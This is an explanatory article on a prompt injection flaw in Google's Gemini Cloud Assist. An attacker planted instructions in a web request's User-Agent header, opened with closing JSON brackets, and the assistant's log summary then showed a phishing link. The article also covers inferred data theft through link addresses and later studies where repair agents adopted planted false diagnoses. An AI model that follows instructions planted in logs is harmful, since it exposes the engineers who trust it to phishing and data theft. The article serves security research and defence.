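# Liv Matan on the Gemini Cloud Assist log-to-prompt injection flaw

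## Logs, AI log summaries and prompt injection before the discovery

In a log-to-prompt injection attack, an outsider writes instructions into a computer system's log, and an AI model later reads and follows them. Liv Matan, a researcher at the security company Tenable, reported on December 19, 2024 that Google Cloud's AI assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, was vulnerable to this attack, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025). Google fixed the flaw by March 2025. That September, Tenable publicized it as the first of three flaws it named the Gemini Trifecta.

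Matan specializes in cloud, application and web security. His speaker biography for *Read Between The Logs* (2025), a conference talk about the flaw, lists earlier findings in Google Cloud, Azure, AWS, Facebook and GitLab. Microsoft has recognized him as a Most Valuable Security Researcher, and he ranked among Google's top eight vulnerability researchers for 2024.

### What a log entry contains

A log is a running record of what a computer system has done. Each log entry describes one event, such as a program crashing or a browser asking for a web page. Engineers read logs to find out why something broke, and security teams read them to find out who broke in. Here is a simplified entry, with invented values, of the kind that Google Cloud stores for a web request:

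```
{
  "timestamp": "2024-12-02T09:14:07Z",
  "httpRequest": {
    "requestMethod": "GET",
    "requestUrl": "shop.example/cart?item=12",
    "requestSize": "412",
    "status": 200,
    "responseSize": "5120",
    "remoteIp": "203.0.113.7",
    "referer": "shop.example/home",
    "userAgent": "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) Firefox/133.0"
  }
}
```

The curly brackets and quotation marks belong to JSON, a common text format, and show where each field begins and ends. Google Cloud's *Interface HttpRequest (11.2.0)* lists fifteen possible fields for the web-request part of a log entry. The system measures many of these values itself, but it copies a few from whatever the sender wrote.

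| Field | What it holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | The system |
| requestMethod | The type of request, such as GET or POST | The sender, normally from a short list of standard words |
| requestUrl | The address requested, including any search terms | The sender |
| requestSize, responseSize | The length of each message in bytes | The system |
| status | The result code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page | The system |
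| remoteIp | The sender's network address | The system, from the connection |
| referer | The page the sender supposedly came from | The sender |
| userAgent | The name of the sender's software | The sender |

The last field comes from the User-Agent header, where the software sending a web request identifies itself. Browsers fill it in automatically, and site owners use it to tell phones from desktops or people from automated crawlers. But anyone with a simple command-line tool can replace the browser's name with a paragraph of English, and the logging system will store that text.

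A stranger can send such a request without an account or password. A public website has to accept requests from strangers, and it logs them as they arrive. Even a service that admits only authorized users must receive a request before it can refuse it, and the refusal is also worth logging. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) likewise focuses on whether a stranger could reach a service over the network, regardless of what Google's permission system would then let the stranger do. The reachable services it lists include Cloud Functions and Cloud Run, which run customers' code on demand, as well as virtual machines, load balancers and file storage.

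Strangers put hostile text into server logs every day, mostly without caring who reads it. Automated scanners send almost any public server requests for addresses with embedded commands, in case it is a vulnerable router. The server returns an error but keeps the requested address in its log.

### Log injection before language models

Programmers knew long before language models that outsiders' text could make a log misleading. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, has had an entry for the problem, *CWE-117*, since July 2006. Its definition, as reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs*, covers any program that builds a log message from outside input without neutralizing the characters that have a special meaning in the log. The catalogue illustrates this with a program that expects a number and, on receiving something else, logs an error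 message together with the input. Suppose an attacker sends "12x", a line break, and then a line of their own:

```
ERROR: Failed to parse val = 12x
INFO: User admin logged out
```

The first line is a real error from the program, but the attacker made up the second, and an investigator reading the file has no way to tell that it is fake.

Attackers put false entries in logs to mislead an audit or cover their tracks, according to CIRCL's *CAPEC Details*, an entry in a companion catalogue of attack methods. VOTD's *Log Neutralization*, a short guide to the weakness, rates it as fairly harmless by itself but dangerous alongside other attacks, because the false entries can mislead the investigation after a break-in.

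Planted text can also affect the program that displays it. Until 2018, the network utility lldptool printed certain text without cleaning it, so an attacker could insert control characters, invisible codes that a terminal acts on instead of displaying. GCVE includes this case among the 241 vulnerabilities it lists under the weakness. CIRCL therefore advises against viewing logs in tools that may interpret such characters.

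The standard remedies are to strip line breaks and control characters, or to accept only input that matches an approved pattern. Stripping works because the dangerous characters are few and known, but an instruction in plain English need not contain any of them. An approved pattern is hard to write for a field like User-Agent, because legitimate software sends thousands of different strings. A log that is clean by the 2006 standard can therefore still contain an instruction to an AI model.

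### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind Gemini and ChatGPT, replies to a prompt, which is all the text it receives for that reply. Part of the prompt usually comes from the application's developer and part from the user. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions the developer never meant it to follow.

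In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's own message. In Tenable's example, a user pastes in a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and reveal saved information. In most early cases, people attacked their own chatbot sessions to get around content rules or read the developer's hidden instructions, so the harm to others was limited.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve while working for somebody else. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the one typing the prompt. The indirect attack was possible because developers had begun connecting models to search engines, email and documents. When the victim asks an innocent question, the application fetches the attacker's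 text to help answer it, and the model follows the instructions in that text.

They tried this on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools, and on test applications they built on the GPT-4 model. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and it followed instructions on the page even when the user could not see them. They demonstrated that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

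Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways to deliver the payload, the text an attacker plants to change the model's behavior. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves it on a web page or in a code repository until a model retrieves it, while in active delivery the attacker sends it to the target, for instance in an email that an AI assistant will process. Planting a payload in a log has elements of both, since the attacker sends a request straight to the victim's server but then has to wait until somebody asks a model about the log entry.

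Two of the consequences they described are especially relevant to cloud assistants. A model could turn an attacker's text into a clickable link, lending it the assistant's credibility while hiding the real address. They also called models with access to a company's technical systems "vulnerable gatekeepers" because an attacker who controls such a model may be able to use whatever it can reach.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

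When an application asks a model to summarize a document, it joins its own instruction and the document into one prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model processes them as a single sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, attributes the weakness to the lack of a hard partition between trusted instructions and outside data, which pass through the same layers of the model.

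Developers try to help the model distinguish their instructions from outside text. They put delimiters around the outside text, label it as untrusted, or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. These measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, labels and warnings as good engineering practice, not as a security boundary. A label is itself text in the prompt, and the model may not give it the weight the developer intended.

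Seven months before Matan's report, Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compared prompt injection to a much older problem in the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line. A caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. The essay also groups prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

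In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but calls the comparison dangerous. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model offers no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model has no separate input for the CV that would stop it from treating that line as an instruction.

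*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports the same view with a formal proof. Current models use the same embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers, for both instructions and data. The paper proves that such a design cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something else enforces the separation between them. This rules out a guarantee, but it leaves open how rarely an attack might succeed against a well-trained model and whether a different architecture could do better.

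*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction in the model's input from the success of the attack, which requires the model to act on that instruction. Anyone can get an instruction into the input with a web request, provided somebody later has a model read the log entry. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the model, the wording and the safeguards around both.

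David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. The damage then depends mainly on what the model has permission to do.

### Gemini Cloud Assist in late 2024

Google announced Gemini Cloud Assist in April 2024 to help teams design, run and optimize applications on its cloud. The journalist Anirban Ghoshal reported at the time that it was in private preview and had a chat interface inside the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage their cloud resources. That month Google also began adding basic data about users and their environment to the assistant's prompts, according to the release notes of Google Cloud (2025). The chat panel was still free and in preview in spring 2025.

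In Logs Explorer, the console page for searching logs, a user could select an entry and click "Explain this log entry". Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance* explains that the logging service then sends the entry's text to Gemini Cloud Assist with a prompt to summarize it, and the summary appears in a side panel. This combines an instruction with outside text, as David C describes, and the outside text includes the User-Agent field.

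On the same page, Google states that the summary uses only that one entry, not other entries or the customer's other resources. In the August 2025 version, Google also warned that the output could be plausible but wrong, and advised users to check it. That warning was about the model's own mistakes, and a user would not have learned from it that a stranger might have written part of the entry being summarized.

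The chat panel had access to more data. Users could type questions in ordinary language, and the assistant could look up the answers through Google Cloud's APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist overview* lists three of these as data sources. The Cloud Asset Inventory API supplied descriptions of the customer's resources and their settings, such as the names of its subnetworks. The assistant could find out which virtual machines were busiest through the Monitoring API and suggest ways to cut costs through the Recommender API.

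Google Cloud's April 2025 documentation included some example questions that would interest an intruder as much as an administrator. A user could ask for every configuration change in the past 24 hours, or for a list of everyone with administrator rights over BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

Logs were not among the three data sources listed in Google's overview, but the chat panel could consult them. Tenable found that this could happen even when the user didn't mention logs. A complaint like an app working for its owner "but not for some users" could lead the assistant to check recent entries. A user might therefore bring a stranger's text into the conversation without opening Logs Explorer or choosing an entry to read.

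At least some of the assistant's answers depended on the user's own permissions. For example, Google required permission to view billing data before the assistant would answer directly about spending. This kept employees from using the assistant to read data they weren't cleared to see. It offered less protection against text that a stranger had planted in the logs, because the person asking about a production fault is often an engineer with broad access, and the assistant would read the planted text in that engineer's session.

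## How the attack worked and how Google fixed it, December 2024 to March 2025

Matan found the flaw while evaluating how Gemini Cloud Assist summarized logs. He noticed that the assistant used the raw text of a log entry, not only its metadata. That text includes the User-Agent field, and Matan wanted to know whether the assistant would follow an instruction placed there.

### The proof of concept

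Tenable attacked a mock victim that had a Cloud Function. Matan sent the function a request with a payload in the User-Agent header. Google's platform recorded the request as usual, so the payload ended up in Cloud Logging, the service that stores customers' log entries.

Matan then took the victim's role, opened the log entry in Logs Explorer and asked Gemini to explain it. Gemini's summary displayed the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* calls it a Google phishing page, presumably because it imitated Google's sign-in screen. Tenable's video of the attack ends with the attacker obtaining the victim's credentials.

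A link like this is more convincing than one in a stranger's email because it appears inside Google's own console, in an answer to a question the user asked. An attacker who got an engineer's login this way could do whatever the engineer could, unless a second check such as a security key stopped them.

Tenable showed that the attack could work on the assistant as it was in late 2024, but did not report how many attempts it took or how often it succeeded.

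### Closing the log entry early

The payload began with punctuation that made the log entry appear to end. In the sample entry shown earlier, the last lines look like this:

```
    "userAgent": "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) Firefox/133.0"
  }
}
```

The final quotation mark ends the browser's name. The first curly bracket then ends the web-request part of the entry, and the second ends the entry as a whole. Tenable's payload started with the same three marks and a comma, followed by the instructions and a colon. Put into the sample entry, it would look roughly like this:

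```
    "userAgent": ""}}, [the attacker's instructions] :"
  }
}
```

To anyone reading from left to right, the browser's name now appears empty and the log entry appears finished, so the instructions that follow look separate from it. According to Tenable, this got Gemini to read the payload as more than part of the log.

Ordinary software would not make this mistake, because correctly written JSON puts a backslash before any quotation mark that belongs to a value. A program parsing the entry would still read one long, unusual browser name. A language model doesn't parse the entry this way, so it may misjudge where the entry ends.

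The trick closely resembles the older log injection attack, but uses brackets instead of a line break. Stripping special characters would have removed the punctuation from Tenable's payload and left only the English instructions. Tenable did not report whether the instructions worked without the punctuation, so it is hard to tell how much the attack's success depended on the punctuation.

### Two ways to trigger the payload

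The victim could trigger the payload by clicking the "Explain this log entry" button, as in the demonstration. But the victim had to select the attacker's entry, and a busy service may produce thousands of entries an hour. An attacker could improve the odds by sending a request that caused an error, since people are more likely to ask about errors.

The other trigger was a question in the chat panel that led the assistant to check the logs. Tenable's example was a user asking for the latest Cloud Function execution in their environment. If an attacker had just sent a request to that function, the log entry answering the question would include text the attacker wrote.

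The payload was also hard to notice because the panel showed only a shortened version of the prompt alongside its answer. To see the full prompt, including the log entry's text, the user had to click "Additional prompt details". Most people have little reason to inspect a prompt the console generated, especially when the answer looks normal.

A user could still have found the text by opening the log entry in Logs Explorer and reading the User-Agent field, which held a paragraph of English instead of the browser's name. But people use the summary to avoid reading each field, and a user who used the chat panel might not have had the entry on screen.

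### What Tenable demonstrated and what it inferred

Tenable described several possible consequences, with different amounts of evidence for each.

| Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A log summary shows the attacker's message and a phishing link | Tenable demonstrated this on a mock victim |
| The victim gives the attacker their credentials | Tenable's video shows this with the mock victim |
| An ordinary chat question triggers the payload | Tenable reported this and gave example questions |
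| Gemini looks up the victim's resources or permission errors and puts the results in a link | Tenable inferred this from the assistant's access to the Cloud Asset API |
| The attacker takes unauthorized actions or gains more access | Tenable named this as a possible outcome |

The resource-lookup scenario would have been the most useful to an attacker. The payload would tell Gemini to list everything the victim had exposed to the internet, or to look for mistakes in the victim's permission settings. Gemini would then write a link to the attacker's server with the findings in the address. When the victim clicked the link, the browser would send the findings to that server. Matan said this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query the victim's assets.

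Parts of this scenario had already worked in the demonstration, where the planted text reached the model and the model put the attacker's link into its answer. The demonstration hadn't proved the step in between, where the model would have to run a query the user hadn't asked for and copy the results into the link's address.

There are good reasons to think it could have done so. The chat assistant already queried the customer's inventory to answer users' questions, according to Google Cloud's 2025 overview. Tenable also got other Gemini products to do similar things. In its test of Gemini's search personalization, planted text made the model put a user's saved information into a link. In its test of the browsing tool, Gemini sent the mock victim's data to Tenable's server, where Tenable captured the request. But each of those products had its own tools and restrictions, so these results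 don't establish what Cloud Assist would have done.

The trigger the victim used may also have mattered. Google Cloud states that the "Explain this log entry" button gives the assistant only that entry. If the same was true in December 2024, a payload triggered by the button may have had no inventory to search. The chat panel was the more plausible route because its functions included looking things up. Tenable's published demonstration used the log summary.

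Shorter accounts can blur this distinction. The abstract for Liv Matan's July 2025 talk warns of phishing or, worse, data exfiltration, and someone who read only the abstract could assume he had demonstrated both. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025) lists the Cloud Asset, Monitoring and Recommender APIs among the services an attacker could send a poisoned request to, but in Tenable's post, those three are interfaces the assistant could use once the payload had reached it.

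There is even less evidence for unauthorized actions. Google's 2025 overview describes Cloud Assist as mostly answering questions and suggesting commands or configuration code. To change something in the victim's cloud, an attacker would probably have had to persuade the user to run a harmful command, which is closer to phishing than to taking control of the assistant.

### Disclosure and severity

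Google acknowledged Matan's report on the day he sent it, December 19, 2024, and confirmed the finding on January 2, 2025. On February 6 it awarded a bounty for reporting the flaw. Google began rolling out a fix later that month and declared the issue fixed on March 5, 76 days after the report. Tenable then asked what had changed, and Google explained on March 13.

Tenable made the flaw public on March 19 in advisory TRA-2025-10, six months before the Gemini Trifecta post drew wider attention to it.

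The advisory rates the flaw as medium without giving reasons. A later Tenable finding, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration through Conversational Analytics*, helps put the rating in context. It describes a flaw in Looker Studio, Google's tool for building reports from data. An attacker could create an AI agent with hidden instructions and attach a victim's data source to it. When the victim sent the agent any message, the agent fetched the data and put it in an image's address. The victim's browser then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out without a click.

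Tenable rated the Looker Studio flaw as high, and had a working method for stealing data through it. The Cloud Assist demonstration ended in a phishing link that the victim still had to click, so a medium rating fits the evidence. A higher rating could have been justified if Tenable had also shown the resource lookup working.

### What the fix changed

Google stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links. Gemini writes links in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the panel used to convert that notation into a link. After the fix, the user sees the notation itself:

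```
see this [link](address)
```

Previously the user would have seen only the words "see this link", with the address hidden behind the last word. Now the address is visible, and the user would have to copy it into a browser to visit it. That makes the phishing attack much less dangerous, because it depended on an easy click and a hidden destination. It also makes the inferred data theft less practical, because the victim would have to copy an address that visibly contained details of their own cloud.

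Google already had similar restrictions elsewhere. Tenable observed that Gemini no longer displayed outside links and images the way it once had, and that it sometimes refused to answer when it detected an injected prompt. The Cloud Assist demonstration still produced a phishing link, so those protections either did not cover log summaries or failed to stop this payload.

The fix acts on the assistant's output. Tenable's account mentions no change to what the assistant reads or how it treats instructions in a log entry. If nothing else changed, an outsider could still get a payload into the prompt and the model might still follow it, so several kinds of harm would remain possible. This is inferred from how the fix works and has not been tested here.

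A payload could make the summary false. Suppose an attacker's request triggers a security warning, and the User-Agent field in the same log entry contains an instruction for the model to describe the event as a routine health check. The engineer reads the summary and doesn't investigate. The fix has no effect here because no link is involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports a related warning from Tenable that poisoned logs could lead to misleading recommendations inside cloud platforms.

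The summary could still contain an address as plain text. Some users will copy an address if the assistant tells them to, particularly if it resembles a real Google one. A phone number for a fake support line would also work, as would a harmful command that the assistant presented as the solution to the user's problem.

Google said that the change covered all "log summarization responses". It is unclear whether it also applied to chat panel answers that draw on logs without summarizing them, as an answer about why an app is failing might.

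Google's advice to developers shows why a defense on the input side would be useful. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety*, a guide to building AI agents, gives an example of a vulnerable prompt, which is just a request to summarize a database record followed by the record itself. The "Explain this log entry" button does much the same with a log entry. Google recommends wrapping the record in tags and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them.

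This would make an attack harder, but an attacker who could guess the tag could probably get around it by writing the closing tag into the User-Agent field, just as Matan wrote the closing brackets in Tenable's payload. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove such tags from the outside text first or choose tag names that an attacker cannot guess.

### Later protections in Gemini Cloud Assist

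The Hacker News reported in September 2025 that Google had also added "more hardening measures" against prompt injection, but did not describe them. In Tenable's account, Google's comments about continued hardening and layered defenses concern the search personalization flaw, so the news report may have combined the responses to separate flaws. A Google post on protecting Gemini in Google Workspace and the Gemini app from prompt injection describes adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Cloud Assist may benefit from the same training if it uses the same models, but Google did not say so in the post.

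For Cloud Assist itself, Google has mainly described limits on what the assistant may do. Google Cloud states that the chat panel can see and modify only what the user can, and that it needs the user's explicit consent before changing a resource. Other AI applications can use Cloud Assist through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Gemini Cloud Assist with third-party tools using MCP*, Cloud Assist can then create, update or delete resources only if the Agent Actions setting is on.

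These limits make the unauthorized actions in Tenable's advisory less likely. They protect less against the data theft that Matan described, because looking up a list of resources changes nothing and so doesn't require consent. The user's own permissions would also usually allow the lookup.

Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Cloud Assist remote MCP server* explains that customers who connect through MCP can turn on Model Armor, an optional guardrail that scans prompts and responses. Google also warns that Model Armor records the entire payload it scans if logging is enabled. A planted instruction could therefore end up in the customer's logs a second time.

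Google has given Cloud Assist more ways to read logs. Logs Explorer now has an "Investigate" button for entries marked as warnings or worse. The button copies the log message into a request for a longer analysis. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations* says that these investigations never use their access to change data. Their findings link to the source data, so a careful user has a better chance of spotting a planted instruction than when the prompt is collapsed.

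In April 2026 Google introduced a feature, in private preview, that lets Cloud Assist investigate alerts in the background without being asked, according to the *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. By default, the background agent can read only telemetry, including logs, and cannot change it. Alerts based on logs do not start these investigations, so an attacker could not start one just by planting text that matched such an alert. But an alert about something else, such as a rise in errors, could still lead the agent to log entries containing text written by an outsider.

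The other feature, in public preview, adds the user's current console page to the assistant's context. According to Google Cloud, this includes all visible text on the screen, and the setting is on by default. A user who asks an unrelated question with Logs Explorer open may therefore send the assistant any text that strangers have written in the displayed log entries. The release notes from January to early August 2026 list no change aimed specifically at planted log text.

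## Matan's case that logs are a new way in, March to September 2025

Tenable's March 2025 advisory covered one flaw in one product, with no claim about other cloud assistants. Matan made a broader argument on July 1 in his talk at fwd:cloudsec, a cloud security conference. Tenable explained it in more detail on September 30 in the post that introduced the Gemini Trifecta.

### From passive record to model input

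Security teams usually worry about whether a log is complete and accurate, and have less reason to worry that reading it could harm them. Tenable called logs "typically passive artifacts" for this reason. Matan argues that logs become a way in for attackers when an assistant summarizes them, because anyone who can write to the log can then write part of the prompt.

Tenable considered logs the most serious case it had found, because strangers can write to them without logging in.

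Liv Matan wrote in the abstract for the talk that a defender analyzing a log could become the victim through "a single wrong click" or an innocent question to the assistant. Companies train their staff to distrust unexpected emails, but security teams read logs to check whether something suspicious has happened. They also have good reason to look closely at strange requests, including the attacker's.

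### The exposed services and spraying

Tenable demonstrated the attack on a Cloud Function, but said an attacker could put a payload in the User-Agent header of a request to any Google Cloud service reachable from the internet, and named ten such services as examples.

| Purpose | Services Tenable named |
|---|---|
| Running customers' code and applications | Cloud Functions, Cloud Run, App Engine, Compute Engine |
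| Receiving and directing requests | Cloud Endpoints, API Gateway, Load Balancing |
| Passing messages and storing files | Pub/Sub, Cloud Storage |
| Serving customers' AI models | Vertex AI Endpoints |

The post gives no separate results for the other nine services. Each service's exposure would also have depended on the customer's logging settings, since a request that isn't logged can't deliver a payload to the assistant.

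Tenable warned that because attackers don't need to log in, they could "spray" payloads across all of Google Cloud's public-facing services instead of choosing a target. The same payload could work on many customers. A link to a fake Google sign-in page is relevant to anyone who uses Google Cloud, and an instruction to list a customer's public resources doesn't need to name those resources.

Spraying could make the attack worthwhile even if it usually failed. Suppose an attacker sends a payload to 100,000 services, and an engineer at one in 1,000 of them asks Gemini about the log entry. If Gemini follows the payload half the time, and one in ten of the engineers who see the link clicks it and signs in, the attacker gets five logins. These rates are invented, and Tenable did not measure the real ones. But Google could probably spot the same strange text arriving at thousands of customers more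 easily than a single targeted request.

### Getting a prompt in and getting data out

Tenable divides an attack on an AI assistant into infiltration, where a prompt could enter through any channel the assistant reads, and exfiltration, where data could leave through any output it produces. Google already restricted Gemini's output, for example by redirecting links through a google.com address and cutting off suspicious responses, so Tenable looked for new ways to get prompts in and for ways to get data out that Google had not yet restricted.

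Google's fix disabled one way for Gemini Cloud Assist to send information out, rather than the route in through planted log entries. If Google later gave the assistant another way to send information, an attacker might be able to use it with the same kind of log entry.

Tenable warned that other sources an attacker can write to, such as the metadata of cloud resources, carry the same risk, but it did not demonstrate an attack through metadata. Metadata includes the names and labels that customers attach to their virtual machines or databases, which Cloud Assist can read when it looks up a customer's resources. Changing them normally requires access to the customer's account, so this attack would mostly suit a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login.

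A later finding supports the broader warning. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) describes an attack through a canvas, a shared workspace for analyzing data with an AI assistant. The attacker gives the canvas assistant hidden instructions and shares the canvas with someone at another organization. When the victim sends any message, even a greeting, the assistant copies the victim's private data into the canvas. The attacker then saves the canvas and refreshes the page to read the data. Tenable rated this flaw high, but the attacker had to get the victim to open a shared canvas and use its assistant, whereas an attacker can plant a log payload without sharing anything with the victim.

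### The comparison with Azure Copilot

Matan also examined Azure Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's cloud, and wrote in the abstract that it did not yet seem "mature enough to be susceptible" to the attack. The abstract doesn't specify what Azure Copilot lacked, but the wording suggests that it could do too little with logs for the attack to work, not that Microsoft had built a better defense.

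If so, the comparison fits Matan's argument that the risk comes from connecting an assistant to outside text. An assistant that can't read a log entry's text is safe from instructions in it, but is also less useful for investigating faults. The result would then apply only to Azure Copilot as it was in mid-2025, and could change once Microsoft let it read more.

### Advice to defenders

In the abstract, Matan promised new techniques for monitoring cloud environments for malicious prompts, focusing on the log sources he expected attackers to target. In its press release, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini*, Tenable gave security teams more general advice to audit logs regularly for planted text and watch for unusual tool use or outbound requests by AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported further recommendations from Tenable, including cleaning the text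 that reaches an assistant and testing AI products with simulated attacks.

Auditing would probably have found the payload in the demonstration if it had included a search for User-Agent values that were unusually long or contained full sentences, because browser names follow familiar patterns. The search would be harder in a field where ordinary users also write freely, such as the search terms in a web address.

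Monitoring the assistant's tools would help against the data theft that Tenable inferred, because Gemini would have had to look up the victim's resources. It would do less against the phishing attack, which only required Gemini to write a message and a link.

### How much social engineering the attack needs

Tenable said that planting a prompt through logs or search history requires "almost no social engineering" (manipulating people into helping with an attack). It compared these routes with the usual indirect attack, where the attacker first has to persuade someone to have an AI model summarize a malicious website.

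This fairly describes how the payload gets in through logs. The attacker sends a request to a server and never has to contact the victim. The victim then has to ask the assistant about the log entry, but people do that in their normal work.

It is a poor description of the whole attack, because in Tenable's demonstration the victim also had to fall for a phishing page, which is a form of social engineering. Tenable acknowledged this in its advisory, which lists misleading the user into a harmful action as the last step. The attacker still had to deceive the user, but did so through Gemini's answer instead of an email.

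Tenable also described planted log entries as harder to detect than the usual routes. But the attack leaves its full text in the victim's log, normally with the sender's network address and the time, so an investigator who suspects an attack can search for it. A malicious web page leaves the victim no such record, and its owner can change the page afterwards.

### Whether it was a new attack class

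Matan's abstract called the discovery "a new attack class in the cloud", and Tenable's post extended the claim to computing in general. The two main techniques it combined, log injection and indirect prompt injection, were already known. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had mentioned Microsoft's Security Copilot among the products that companies were building language models into, but they did not test planting instructions in logs.

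The idea of misleading an AI system through telemetry also predated Matan's work. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. In the later conference version, they note that Molina-Markham and colleagues had already shown that false telemetry could affect AI systems that defend networks. Those systems used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The attacker needed privileged access to the victim's system, while Matan's needed no account and no access beyond a public web address.

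In late 2024, the security company LevelBlue published *When User Input Lines Are Blurred*, which also came close to anticipating Matan's idea. It urged developers to treat everything an AI model reads as untrusted, but its main example was an assistant that reads incoming email, and it did not discuss logs.

Matan may therefore have been the first to show that a stranger could plant instructions for a language model in a cloud customer's logs, though an earlier proposal could easily sit unnoticed in a blog post or a conference talk. In its own post, Tenable calls the log route a form of indirect prompt injection, which suggests a new route for a known attack rather than a new attack class.

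Other researchers soon claimed firsts of their own:

- In August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues called their work the "very first security assessment" of AI for IT operations. They used the term "telemetry injection" because their attack also covered measurements and traces.
- Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, described cloud logs as a "previously unevaluated" route for indirect prompt injection.
- Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, defined "log-substrate prompt injection" as a distinct subclass.
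- Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, introduced the term "passive prompt injection" for payloads that wait in stored logs until an analyst queries a model.

All four came after Tenable's March 2025 advisory. The advisory matters for deciding who was first because LevelBlue published on planting instructions in log files in September 2025, a few weeks before Tenable's longer post. Shah does not cite Matan, and neither do Pandey and Bhujang, so they may have reached the idea independently. The later claims can still be accurate where they concern systematic testing, which Matan had not published.

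Pandey and Bhujang make the best case for treating logs separately from other forms of indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to do anything extra to deliver the prompt, because the victim's systems log the traffic anyway. Security logs are supposed to contain hostile material, so a developer can't reasonably assume that the text is safe. A single request can carry both an attack and an instruction to describe that attack as harmless. Security teams also rely on logs to discover break-ins, which is not usually true of malicious web pages or emails that contain hidden instructions.

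### The Gemini Trifecta and its reception

Tenable publicized the Cloud Assist flaw with two others. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes how a malicious website could add instructions to a visitor's Google search history, which Gemini later read and followed. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes the third flaw, in which an injected prompt could make Gemini send a user's saved information and location to an attacker's server.

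Publicizing the three flaws together made it harder to see how serious each one was. The headline of the press release on KBI.Media says the flaws "could have let hackers steal data from millions". The release mainly describes the theft of saved information and location data, which the other two flaws made possible. It doesn't explain the figure of millions.

Tenable's advisories are more restrained, rating the Cloud Assist and search flaws as medium and only the browsing flaw as high. The higher rating makes sense because the browsing flaw could send data out without the user clicking a link. The release also says attackers didn't need "even phishing emails", which is literally true of the Cloud Assist attack but leaves out its phishing page.

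Some news coverage blurred the differences further. SecurityBrief UK's *Critical Gemini flaws exposed risks of AI-enabled data theft* (2025) called all three flaws critical, although Tenable had given none of them that rating. Bovenizer (2025) put the undemonstrated cloud scenario in the headline, *Gemini bugs could have given attackers access to cloud assets*. SecurityWeek quoted Tenable's more cautious wording that looking up a victim's resources "should be possible". But it wrote that all three attacks needed little or no social engineering, then explained that the search attack required convincing someone to visit a malicious website.

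SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) called the browsing flaw "perhaps most concerning", in line with Tenable's ratings. It also warned that even experienced administrators could miss an instruction planted in a log. SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine and SiliconANGLE relied on Tenable's account and included no comment from outside researchers on whether the log attack was new or how well it would work against other assistants.

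## What others found when they tested planted log text, August 2025 to late 2026

Tenable demonstrated its attack on one product and published no success rate. Between August 2025 and late 2026, other researchers planted text in logs and similar records, and several counted how often AI models acted on it. They mostly used their own test systems, and none reported testing Gemini Cloud Assist.

### Agents that repair systems

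In August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues tested AI agents that diagnose faults and recommend or carry out a repair. Their attack tool sends many malformed requests to a public website. The telemetry records the resulting errors along with the attacker's text, and a burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent's investigation.

The payloads offered a false explanation for the errors and a matching fix. One blamed an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a software source the attacker controlled. The agent adopted this diagnosis and added the server's real version number, which it had looked up itself. That detail would have made the advice more believable to a human reviewer.

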